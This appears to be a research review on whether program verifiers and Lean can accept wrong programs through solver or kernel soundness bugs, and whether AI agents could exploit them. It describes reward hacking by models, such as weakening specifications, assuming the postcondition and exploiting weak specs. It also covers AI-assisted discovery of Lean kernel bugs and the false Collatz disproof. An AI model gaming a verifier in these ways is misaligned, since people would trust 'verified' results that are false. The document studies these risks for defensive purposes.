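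Incompleteness is also likely to be more common than unsoundness because a verifier rejects whatever it cannot prove. A defect that loses a useful fact only makes the verifier too strict. To accept a wrong program, the verifier has to assume something false or skip a necessary check. A verifier could therefore have many defects and still rarely accept a wrong program.

However, the small grammars explain a good part of the result. XDsmith leaves out loops and changes to memory, and BCC leaves out almost everything except arithmetic and control flow. These omissions allow the tester to know the right verdict, but they also exclude much of what makes verification difficult. People did find soundness bugs in Dafny's verifier through compiler tests, close reading of the rules, tests of real verified systems and ordinary development, but none by comparing the verifier's verdict with a known answer.

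Rejections of correct programs may also deserve more attention than they get. Donaldson describes Equifuzz, a fuzzer for commercial tools that check whether a hardware design matches a program. It found completeness and soundness bugs in these tools, and the two often had the same cause, so a tool that wrongly rejected a true claim would also accept a false one. The comparison with Dafny is imperfect because the hardware tools had computed a wrong value, whereas Dafny and Boogie often fail to find a proof. Still, a developer cannot tell which has happened without investigating the rejection.

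Donaldson thinks verification tools are worth fuzzing but is "not fully sold" on how dangerous their bugs are. The studies of Dafny and Boogie can't settle that question, because they count defects in the tools and don't measure how often a programmer or an AI agent submits a wrong program that passes because of a defect.

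## Whether a program can reach a solver bug

Testers who fuzz Z3 or cvc5 give formulas directly to the solver and can write anything the input language allows. A Dafny programmer writes only the program, and Dafny and Boogie turn it into formulas. A solver bug therefore harms the programmer only if some program makes the verifier produce a formula that triggers it. The bug must also occur in the solver version and with the options that the verifier uses. Programs have recently exposed at least one solver bug this way, but nobody seems to have measured how many others they could expose.

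### Why many solver bugs may be out of reach

Losavio and colleagues, who tested Boogie with random programs, suggest that solver bugs are hard to trigger through a verifier, except through language features that interact directly with the solver. They reason that exposing a bug usually takes specially built constraints, and that Boogie's translation adds a layer between the program and the solver. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, because their tool generates programs without regard to known solver bugs.

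There is better evidence that verifiers send solvers a narrow range of formulas. Shah and colleagues built their solver, Sundance, to handle equality, linear arithmetic, datatypes (such as lists and trees) and "for all" statements, but not strings, bit-vectors or nonlinear arithmetic. Of the queries in their study, it still supports 91.3% of those from four Verus projects, 93.0% of those from Dafny and 97.1% of those from F*. Most of the soundness bugs that OpFuzz found, according to the totals in Winterer's thesis, involved strings or nonlinear arithmetic. Some of the bugs that Sun and colleagues found with Once4All were in theories that were new or that only one solver supports. A typical Dafny query contains nothing that would make the solver run most of the code for these theories.

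These percentages are of queries, though, and a project has many queries. For the two Dafny projects in the benchmarks, the unsupported 7% is nearly 900 queries. Theories that verifiers use constantly have had bugs too. Winterer and colleagues report that the bugs OpFuzz found affected most of SMT-LIB's standard logics, including those for linear arithmetic.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* comes closest to a direct check. The project's tests found soundness defects in several SMT solvers, including wrong unsat results from Z3. The paper reports that none of the Verus queries the project certified can trigger these defects, because Verus does not use the features or set the options involved. This is what the argument from narrow formulas predicts. But the check covers only a handful of defects, and the queries come from 20 Rust packages that the project produced.

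### The solver that a verifier actually runs

Verifiers also configure the solver in their own way. One Verus query in SMT-LIB's benchmark collection, for example, comes with nine option settings for Z3. Verifiers often switch off general-purpose features, which makes bugs in those features harder to reach. But custom settings also make fuzzing results harder to apply to verifiers, because the published totals don't show which of the bugs found under non-default options depend on settings that a verifier uses.

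The same query is 1.6 megabytes, over 300 times the average size of the failing formulas that Once4All produced. Fuzzers thus spend most of their time on formulas very different from a verifier's. A bug that a fuzzer finds in a tiny formula may therefore never affect a Dafny user, and a long fuzzing run that finds no bugs is only weak evidence that the solver handles thousands of lines of axioms correctly.

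Whether a program can reach a solver bug also depends on the solver's version. According to Dafny's undated help page *Why do I need to keep using an old version of Z3?*, Dafny's developers would like to upgrade, if only to get bug fixes, but newer versions of Z3 do worse on many of Dafny's formulas. Staying on an old version avoids bugs introduced in later releases but keeps all the bugs that those releases fixed.

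### Bugs that came to light through applications

Winterer and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper on semantic fusion that almost all critical bugs then known in Z3 and CVC4 had been found directly through "client applications", the programs that call a solver. This appears to be strong evidence that ordinary use can reach solver bugs. In the same passage, they wrote that soundness bugs in the two solvers are rare and that users' trust in the solvers is justified.

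The remark shows that real software reached many solver bugs, but not how many of them could have made a verifier accept a wrong program. The client applications include tools that generate tests or synthesize programs, which send solvers different kinds of formulas than verifiers do. Few fuzzers before 2019 could recognize a wrong answer, so applications had little competition from them in finding such bugs. "Critical" also covers wrong "sat" answers, which are easier to notice.

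TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a 2026 case in which the team found a wrong unsat while testing its own verifier, NAVe. NAVe checks programs written in Noir, a language for zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs let someone show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. Blockchain projects use them to protect large sums of money, so a wrong "verified" verdict could be expensive.

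Zero-knowledge programs do their arithmetic in a finite field, in which numbers wrap around at a large prime. NAVe turns a program into equations over this field, adds the negation of the property to be proved, and sends the result to cvc5. Suppose a program declares a one-bit variable w. The declaration becomes the equation w × (w - 1) = 0, and the negated property is that w is neither 0 nor 1. No value of w satisfies both, so cvc5 should return unsat, which proves that w is always a bit.

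The bug was in cvc5's split solver, which is designed for formulas that build numbers out of bits. A group of n bits can only represent numbers below 2 to the power n. If a formula requires the group to represent a larger number, the solver can correctly conclude that the formula has no solution. This reasoning is valid only if every variable in the group is a bit. The faulty code compared the sizes before checking this, so it could declare a contradiction where none existed.

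The TBTL team noticed the wrong answer while running NAVe on a suite of Noir programs. They reduced the failing formula to five lines and fixed the bug by moving six lines of code. Alex Ozdemir, one of the split solver's original authors, confirmed the bug and approved the fix, which cvc5's developers merged on 27 February 2026.

This case shows that translation does not always keep programs away from solver bugs. NAVe's formulas go through two translations, from Noir into a lower-level circuit language and then into the solver's input language, but the solver still wrongly returned unsat for one formula. Whether a feature is obscure also depends on the verifier. Dafny users have no reason to worry about cvc5's finite-field code, but NAVe depends on it for every proof, as does the open-source version of Picus, another verifier for zero-knowledge circuits. TBTL says the bug could have led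 these tools to approve a faulty program, but does not report that it did.

Reports of wrong answers from Z3 also continue. Leonardo de Moura, who started Z3 and later created the proof assistant Lean, wrote in March 2026 that users still regularly find wrong results in Z3, and that the tools built on it add errors of their own. Z3's *Soundness Bug Detector & Reproducer* (2026) describes an AI agent that the project added in January 2026 to reproduce reported soundness bugs. The project would have little use for this agent if such reports had stopped. But many people use Z3 for purposes other than program verification, such as mathematics and hardware checking, so a user's report need not involve a verifier.

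### Checking the answers that verifiers accepted

Another approach is to check whether Z3 was right on queries where a verifier has already accepted its answer. Shah and colleagues did not set out to do this, but their results allow a partial check. They ran Sundance on 21,531 queries from finished Verus, Dafny and F* projects, all of which developers had verified with Z3. Sundance returned unsat for about 16,200 of the queries within a minute, with a proof each time. A separate checker accepted every proof except one, on which it ran out of time.

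For about three quarters of the queries, there is good independent evidence that Z3 was right to return unsat, although the proof checker can use an SMT solver to confirm individual steps. More importantly, the other quarter remains unconfirmed. Any query that Z3 wrongly accepted would be among the roughly 5,300 that Sundance failed to solve, because a sound solver could not have proved it. Most of those were probably just too hard for Sundance. On the newer set of Verus queries, cvc5 left fewer in doubt, returning unsat for 95.3% compared with Sundance's 90.2%.

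*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* leaves no such gap for the 20 packages. Its verified checkers confirmed Z3's unsat for all 3,726 queries, so none of those answers was wrong. In a separate run on Verus's standard library, which other people wrote, the checkers confirmed 95.9% of the proof obligations, and the remaining 87 are supported only by Z3's answer.

All these queries come from code that people or AI agents had worked on until it passed, and most of that code is presumably correct. When a program is correct and well annotated, its queries have no solutions, so the solver cannot return a wrong unsat. A better test would give the verifier programs that are likely to be wrong.

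The *Zero-Trust* project did this on a small scale. It made 500 random changes to verified code, such as replacing an operator or deleting a statement, and ran Verus on the results. Eight of the altered programs did not compile. Verus rejected 396 of the other 492 and accepted 96.

An AI agent then worked out why the 96 had passed:

| Why Verus accepted the altered program | Programs |
|---|---|
| The change only made a checker reject more, which its specification allows | 32 |
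| The change was in code whose output other, verified code checks | 25 |
| The function had no postcondition, or still satisfied it | 19 |
| The change made no difference to behaviour | 10 |
| The change affected how the program reports its verdict, which the proof did not cover | 5 |
| The specification left the changed value open | 5 |

None of the 96 pointed to a bug in how Verus generates its formulas, and all of them can be explained without a solver bug. In this experiment, gaps in the specifications explain far more of the accepted changes than bugs in the tools do. The sample is small, though, and the agent classified the programs mainly by reading the code. Random edits are also weak evidence of what would happen if somebody looked for a bug on purpose.

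### The missing measurement

No published study appears to estimate the most useful number, the fraction of known wrong-unsat bugs that some program can trigger after passing a verifier's front end, which reads the program and checks that it is well formed. Without it, a Dafny user cannot judge from the 483 soundness reports in Winterer's thesis how exposed a proof is. The total would mostly concern other users if verifiers could reach only 1% of the wrong unsats among those reports, but it would be alarming if they could reach half.

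The list of bugs to start from is incomplete, because most fuzzing papers do not separate wrong unsat results from wrong sat results. The answer would also differ between verifiers, as the finite-field bug shows. A single program can prove that a bug is reachable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the bug is unreachable.

It is hard to tell from a verified project's history whether a solver bug ever affected it. If Z3's developers fix a bug that gave a wrong unsat result, any proof that depended on that result should fail after the upgrade. But proofs often fail after an upgrade anyway, because verifiers are brittle and newer versions of Z3 handle some of Dafny's formulas worse. A developer whose proof breaks will usually add a hint or reword the code until it passes again, without asking whether the old proof was valid. Some solver bugs may therefore have affected verified programs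 without anyone noticing.

Testers usually find a bug in the verifier itself by writing a program that triggers it, so they already know that a program can reach it. They find solver bugs as formulas, and must then check whether any program produces those formulas. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* mentions three soundness bugs in Verus's front end. Each lets an ordinary program pass with a false postcondition, even though the program contains no command telling Verus to skip a check. Z3 correctly returns unsat in these cases, so neither a better solver nor a proof certificate for its answer would have prevented the bugs.

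## What AI systems have done when a checker had a flaw

An AI agent can get a worthless program past a verifier even if the verifier and the solver have no bugs, usually by proving something weaker than the task required. People have also used AI to find real soundness bugs, and in July 2026 one person used such a bug to publish a false disproof of a famous conjecture. Nearly all the evidence about AI and real soundness bugs comes from proof assistants, especially Lean, rather than SMT-based verifiers.

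### Cheating that needs no bug

Ma and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train language models to write verified programs. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Their models write programs for Dafny and Nagini, the Viper-based verifier for Python, and most of the score comes from the verifier's output. This training risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise the score without doing what the researchers wanted.

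Ma and colleagues guard against two ways of doing this. One is for the model to change the specification. Suppose it has written an absolute-value method that returns the wrong result for some negative inputs. The model could delete the postcondition that the result is at least 0, or add a precondition that x is at least 0. The verifier would then rightly accept the method, because it meets the weaker specification.

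The model can also leave the specification unchanged and assume what it was supposed to prove. Verification languages have statements that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, which programmers use while a proof is unfinished. If the model adds the assumption "y >= 0" at the end of the faulty method, the postcondition follows from it.

An integrity audit checks every submission for both kinds of cheating. It extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. Any clause the model weakened, strengthened, dropped or added counts as a failure. The audit also searches for unchecked assumptions, axioms, lemmas accepted without proof, and instructions to skip part of the program. These are allowed only if the person who wrote the task put them there. The model can run the audit on its own work before submitting.

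The score starts with the weighted fraction of proof obligations that the program meets. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four array accesses that must stay within bounds. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety checks a weight of 0.5. A program that meets one postcondition and all four safety checks gets

```
(1 × 1/2  +  0.5 × 4/4) / (1 + 0.5)  =  0.67
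```

A complete and honest proof raises this fraction to 1 and earns a bonus of 2, for a total of 3. If the model instead rewrites the postcondition it could not prove, it loses 1 point and gets no bonus, so it scores at most 0. If it assumes the postcondition, it loses 3 points and scores at most -2. The possible scores are:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies, with the specification and proof intact | 2 to 3 |
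| Honest attempt that proves only part of what it should | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies only because the specification changed | -1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | -1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | -2 or less |

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a model that never completes an honest proof can't lower its score by cheating. Partial credit raises the score for an honest but incomplete proof, which weakens the incentive to cheat. Ma and colleagues also fix the list of obligations before the model starts, so it can't earn credit by setting itself easy ones, such as the loop invariant "true". When the task is only to write annotations, they take facts from a finished proof, hide them from the model, and test whether its annotations are strong enough to prove those facts.

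The largest model they trained, a version of Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, improved on all the benchmarks. SWE-Proof consists of tasks based on real changes to Python projects, and HumanEval-Verus played no part in the training:

| Benchmark and task | Verified before training | Verified after training |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code and proof | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| DafnyBench, annotations only | 67.4% | 76.7% |
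| SWE-Proof, code and proof | 56.3% | 100% |
| SWE-Proof, annotations only | 3.1% | 68.8% |
| HumanEval-Verus, code and proof | 17.2% | 36.6% |

A program counts as verified here only if it passes both the verifier and the audit, so cheating that the audit catches can't explain the gains. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, the same model reached 71.0% on the first task. A second model that specializes in annotations contributed 4.8 percentage points of the 93.5%.

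In another experiment, the model had to fix a bug in a real Python project and also write a verified Nagini program that captured the behaviour the fix required. At the start of training on this task, 76.1% of its attempts included a verified program with an intact specification, but only 59.6% included a fix that passed the project's own tests, which the model never saw. In at least 16.5% of attempts, then, the proof succeeded and the fix failed. These proofs were honest, but Nagini checked a separate program that described the fix, and nothing tied the proof to the code that would run.

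### When the specification is already weak

An audit that keeps the specification fixed is only as good as that specification. Max Tan's master's thesis at MIT, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes training open models on Dafny tasks adapted from ordinary programming problems, many of which had poor specifications. The verified score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. This did not require a bug in Dafny, because the programs met their specifications, just as "y := 0" meets the weak specification of the absolute-value method.

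Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications and let the model revise its work over several turns. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because Tan changed both the tasks and the training method, the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the original success was hacking. Still, anyone who took "verified" to mean "solved" would have badly overestimated the model's success from the original 58.1%.

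The problem gets worse if the model also writes the specification. Ma and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models asked to do this produced weakened specifications. Their method avoids this by always giving the model the specification, so a person or some other trusted process has to write it.

Mathematicians face a similar problem when AI translates a written proof into Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of translations that Lean accepted even though they did not match the original text. One is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The paper reports that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. Lean's acceptance still supports the formal theorem, but it does not support the written argument, which could contain a separate mistake.

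Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a general automatic test for whether a translation is faithful, and somebody still has to compare a particular theorem's formal statement with the intended one. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that translations usually go wrong.

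Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that AI-written Lean code is important evidence, but that readers need to run some tests on it first. It rejects both the view that Lean code is conclusive and the view that soundness bugs and reward hacking make Lean's verdict nearly worthless. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on the collection.

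A good specification can also leave out part of the software. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems covers compressing data and then decompressing it. *Who Watches the Watchers*, an April 2026 blog post, reports bugs in the result. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, which the proofs did not cover. Nothing suggests that the agents cheated.

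### Bugs that people found with AI

The standard way to demonstrate a soundness bug in a proof assistant is to prove False, a statement that should have no proof. Anyone with such a proof can derive every other statement, including "1 = 2". Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people had already found soundness bugs of this kind in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In 2026, people found them faster with AI. With tips from experts, Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq.

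The record for Lean is more detailed, because its developers published notes on each fix. Most of the kernel bugs involve metaprogramming. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. These programs can send definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing the checks in Lean's front end, and the kernel is supposed to reject any bad ones. For proofs that might be faked, Lean's developers recommend comparator, which runs the untrusted code in isolation, exports the finished proof, and checks it against a trusted statement of the theorem. Users can also check the proof with nanoda, an independent version of the kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

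Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the risk as limited, because only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such code already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not put Comparator users at risk.

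The fix for the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" came six days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more bugs, using an AI system that specializes in cybersecurity. They found six more mistakes in the kernel and the code around it, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) classifies three as soundness problems, one as a possible soundness problem and two as neither. Only one of the six affected people who relied on comparator, and nanoda caught all six.

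Using OpenAI's internal models, Selsam reported three more ways to prove False, two through errors in the kernel and one through memory corruption in the runtime. An OpenAI agent then built two working exploits for one of the kernel errors, and nanoda caught both. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) notes that nanoda accepted the false proof based on the other kernel error. The kernel and nanoda both accepted this proof, although different people wrote them in different programming languages.

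| Fixed in 2026 | Problem | Who found it, and with which AI | Independent checker nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | One kernel soundness bug | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | – |
| 28 July | The Collatz bug | Kumar, with an unnamed AI system | Old version fooled by a separate bug |
| 10 August | Three soundness problems and one possible one | Selsam, with a cybersecurity AI at OpenAI | Caught all |
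| 21 August | Two kernel soundness bugs | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Caught one, missed the other |
| 21 August | Memory corruption in the runtime | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Not affected |

All three problems fixed on 21 August require a deliberately constructed input. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says that they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for projects that process only their own code. They are therefore less of a concern for a mathematician who writes proofs by hand than for somebody who trains an AI model against Lean or accepts an agent's proof without reading it, since the model or agent is then the untrusted source.

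These notes describe the search as adversarial testing, so people had apparently asked the models to look for flaws. Finding a bug on request shows that a model is skilled, but not that it tends to cheat. However, in the blog post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, written by Max and Thomas, who both work with formal methods, Max considers it unclear whether OpenAI found all its bugs deliberately or came across some because a model was reward hacking during training. He offers no evidence that this happened, but if it did, those bugs would be much better evidence of how models behave under pressure to get a proof accepted.

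AI can also find a bug in a checker while doing other work. The security company Trail of Bits was trying out a new code-review method with GPT-5.6 when it found a flaw that made Lean 4.33.1 display a short, invalid "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the flaw to a low-level text-handling function, not the kernel. When run, the function behaved differently from its logical definition. The proof relies on an extra axiom, which shows up when a user asks Lean to list the proof's axioms. Lean's developers have since fixed the function.

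### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have tried to prove it for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the conjecture. It contained none of the placeholders that mark an unfinished Lean proof, and both the kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel, reduced it to a small proof of False, and reported it. De Moura writes that the team had a fix ready within an hour, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

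The kernel had failed to check one kind of argument in certain complicated data type definitions. Nothing else depended on that argument, so the kernel dropped it before type checking and could accept a malformed definition. Lean's front end does check the argument, so the bug could be triggered only by sending the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura calls it a mistake in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic. The distinction matters to logicians because the theory behind earlier proofs still stands, but it doesn't help a user whose copy of Lean has accepted a false theorem.

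Comparator did not prevent the problem because the malformed definition survived the export. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the old version missed the problem because of an unrelated one. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the kernel bug became public. Kumar's proof was built to exploit both bugs. The place the kernel never inspected held an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

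De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. This seems right but incomplete. The usual argument for a second checker is that two programs are unlikely to fail on the same input by chance, but this input was built deliberately. Someone trying to fool both checkers only has to find one bug in each and a way to combine them. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because it had copied the bug along with this part of the official kernel's design. Its developers are trying to prove the kernel correct, and de Moura expects they would have found the mistake when they reached that part.

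### What is known about intent

By Max's account, Kumar knowingly published the false Collatz proof to make a point about Lean, and the AI helped him write it. In a comment on his post about Lean bugs, Max writes that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to promote his new company, which works with Candle, a verified proof checker that Kumar helped create. The Lean team also credits Kumar with the discovery. The available accounts do not support the claim that the AI set out to solve the problem, failed, and deceived its user.

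How much the AI contributed is less clear. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that his proof appeared so soon after the nanoda bug became public, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. This suggests that the model played some part in combining the two bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has suggested another possible reason for the timing: models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. Neither explanation shows whether Kumar asked the model to look for a bug or the model resorted to one while attempting a genuine proof. De Moura seems to think the model's role was substantial. Openwall (2026), a site for security announcements, quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", and he expects more cases.

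A model may also rely on a bug without intending to. In a May 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute described the earlier "DeepSeek bug", in which a language model used a flaw while proving theorems. Rute had not seen the model's reasoning, but suggested that the faulty step may have looked legitimate to it. Training could easily produce this behaviour, because if a step happens to get proofs accepted, the model will use it more often, whether or not it represents the step as invalid.

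Max and Thomas both expect AI systems to find and exploit more soundness bugs, but they disagree about whether a false proof could fool experts for long. They have bet $256 on whether, within a year of their post, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass comparator and get at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers before anyone finds a flaw in it. Max thinks one will, because reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat and the models keep getting better at it.

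Thomas bets against this because people can inspect a Lean proof in many ways, and an exploit has to look normal in all of them. The malformed definition in the Collatz proof, for example, causes an error if somebody writes it out as ordinary source code and loads it again. Max concedes that anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. The proof was also a poor test of how easily a false result can go unnoticed, because it claimed to settle one of the best-known open problems in mathematics and experts were bound to examine it.

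### No public case in an SMT-based verifier

As of 5 December 2026, no public case appears to show an AI agent getting a wrong program past a Z3-based or cvc5-based verifier through a solver bug. The closest documented events each differ from this in at least one way. TBTL found a wrong unsat result from cvc5 that reached a real verifier, but the company found it while testing its own tool. Tan's models got unsatisfactory programs past Dafny, but through weak specifications.

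The absence of a known case is weaker evidence here than it would be for Lean, because few people re-examine a method that Dafny has accepted, while a posted refutation of the Collatz conjecture draws immediate scrutiny. The audit that Ma and colleagues use also would not flag a method that passed because the solver wrongly returned unsat. The specification would be unchanged and the proof would contain no forbidden assumptions, so the model would receive the full bonus.

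## The argument that AI-written code could be steered toward verifier bugs

With no public case to examine, the concern about AI agents and solver bugs rests on an argument about what could happen. Max and Thomas make the argument for Lean in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*: if a proof tool has flaws and developers train agents to get proofs past it, the agents will end up exploiting the flaws. Applied to a verifier such as Dafny, the argument has five premises:

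1. SMT solvers still have bugs that produce wrong unsats.
2. Some programs can trigger those bugs through a verifier.
3. An AI agent writes enough of the program to affect whether it triggers one.
4. Something makes the agent's programs more likely to trigger a bug than other programs are.
5. Nobody notices that the verdict is false.

Solvers still have bugs, since users were reporting wrong answers from Z3 in 2026. The finite-field bug in cvc5 shows that programs can trigger at least one wrong "unsat" result, though nobody has measured how many others they can trigger.

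Agents also write a large part of what the verifier checks. Ma and colleagues give their model a fixed specification and let it work against a live verifier for up to 20 turns. The model can submit several versions, and only the best one counts. AxDafny, Breen and colleagues' agent, writes the implementation, the invariants, the assertions and the arguments that loops and recursion terminate. All of this ends up in the solver's queries. Neither an agent nor a human programmer writes the translation or the background axioms. The main difference between them is that an agent can try far more versions.

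Most of the dispute is therefore about whether anything makes an agent's programs more likely to trigger the bugs. A program could trigger one by chance, or because the agent retried until a program passed the verifier. Training could also have rewarded a habit that happens to trigger a bug, or the agent could be looking for one on purpose.

### Chance

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for systems that generate many candidates and submit one that the verifier accepts. Let p be the fraction of candidates that are correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The fraction of accepted candidates that are wrong is then

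```
(1 - p) × f  /  (p × t  +  (1 - p) × f)
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of an agent's programs are correct, the verifier accepts 60% of those, and it accepts a wrong program with probability 0.00001. Out of a million programs, it accepts 180,000 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so about 4 in 100,000 accepted programs are wrong.

Generating more candidates does not improve this fraction. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that this limits any system that retries against an imperfect checker. They studied unit tests and treated proof checkers as free of false acceptances. If the invented rate were right, treating proof checkers this way would be a good approximation for most purposes.

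The approximation gets worse as tasks get harder. If only one candidate in 10,000 is correct and the other numbers stay the same, about 14% of the accepted programs are wrong. The verifier is just as reliable, but very few of the programs it checks are now correct.

### Many retries

The extreme case is a task with no correct solution. Suppose someone writes a specification that requires the absolute-value method to return a result that is at least 0 and also equal to x. No method can do this for x = -1, so every acceptance is false. If each attempt independently has the same invented 0.00001 chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts passes is

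```
1 - (1 - 0.00001)^10,000  =  about 9.5%
```

The same calculation applies to a task that has a solution the agent never finds. Ten thousand attempts is a lot but not unrealistic, since some of the data Iyengar analyses contain 10,000 samples per problem. Each time a task comes up in training, Ma and colleagues' largest model makes eight tries of up to 20 turns each, or at most 160 attempts. At the invented rate, the chance of a false acceptance in 160 attempts is 0.16%.

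Retrying also concentrates the errors in the impossible tasks. Suppose an agent has 1,000 tasks, of which 990 are like the first example and ten are impossible, and makes up to 10,000 attempts at each. The expected number of wrong programs is 0.04 from the 990 ordinary tasks and 0.95 from the ten impossible ones. The impossible tasks are 1% of the total but account for about 96% of the expected errors. A "verified" verdict after thousands of failures therefore deserves less trust than one on the third attempt.

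These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten independent attempts would solve 96% of them, but the measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Checkers' mistakes are correlated too. On another set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

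Solver bugs are probably even more correlated, because whether a bug appears depends on the form of the query, and attempts at the same task produce similar queries. Suppose one task in 1,000 leads to queries of a vulnerable form, 1% of wrong attempts at such a task pass, and no wrong attempt at any other task does. The average rate is still 0.00001 per attempt, but 10,000 attempts at a randomly chosen impossible task would succeed only about 0.1% of the time, rather than 9.5%, because no number of attempts would succeed on the other 999 in every 1,000 tasks.

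Correlation between attempts could also raise the risk. An agent revises its program in response to the verifier's errors, so its attempts are not independent. If those revisions happened to move toward a form that triggers a verifier bug, the agent would reach it sooner than it would through independent attempts. Nobody has shown whether this happens.

The actual rate is unknown. The random tests of Boogie suggest a rate lower than the invented one, but only for very simple programs. The *Zero-Trust* project's 500 random edits to verified Rust code are more realistic but far too few to reveal such a rare error.

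A rate measured on one set of programs may also not apply to another. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of small Python tasks, and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is probably because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to correct, so fewer tests catch them. The same trend may not hold for verifiers, since being nearly correct does not obviously help a program trigger a solver bug. Still, the rate for programs written by an AI agent could differ a lot from the rate for random or human-written ones.

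### A habit learned from reward

Training changes which programs an agent writes, so an agent that rarely triggers a verifier bug at first could come to trigger it often. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that supply training rewards. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it.

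Random errors in the reward mostly slow learning down. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a maths benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under correct rewards. Errors that the model can repeat are more dangerous, and solver bugs are normally repeatable because the same query, solver version and settings usually give the same wrong answer.

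In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted repeatable errors in a checker and used it to train small models on sums such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756. The checker accepted every correct answer, but also any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

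Whether training made the pattern more common depended on how often the model produced it beforehand and on whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Rare patterns could spread if they were associated with correct answers, because the model learned them along with the correct behaviour, but they became rarer if they were associated with wrong answers, because other behaviour earned more reward.

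This suggests how a model could learn to trigger a solver bug regularly. Suppose a certain way of writing invariants usually helps the model produce valid proofs but occasionally triggers a wrong unsat. Training would reinforce that style because of the valid proofs, and false acceptances would increase with it. A pattern whose only effect is to trigger the bug would be more likely to disappear, unless the model produced it often enough at the start. Both conclusions are extrapolations from an arithmetic task with artificial errors.

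Many training methods assign credit in a way that gives a lone false acceptance unusual influence. Ma and colleagues, like much of the field, use a method that takes a group of attempts at the same task and weights each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and one of eight attempts at an impossible task is falsely accepted. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so that attempt gets a weight of about +2.6 and the others get about -0.4. On an easier task where four of the eight attempts pass, each success gets only +1.

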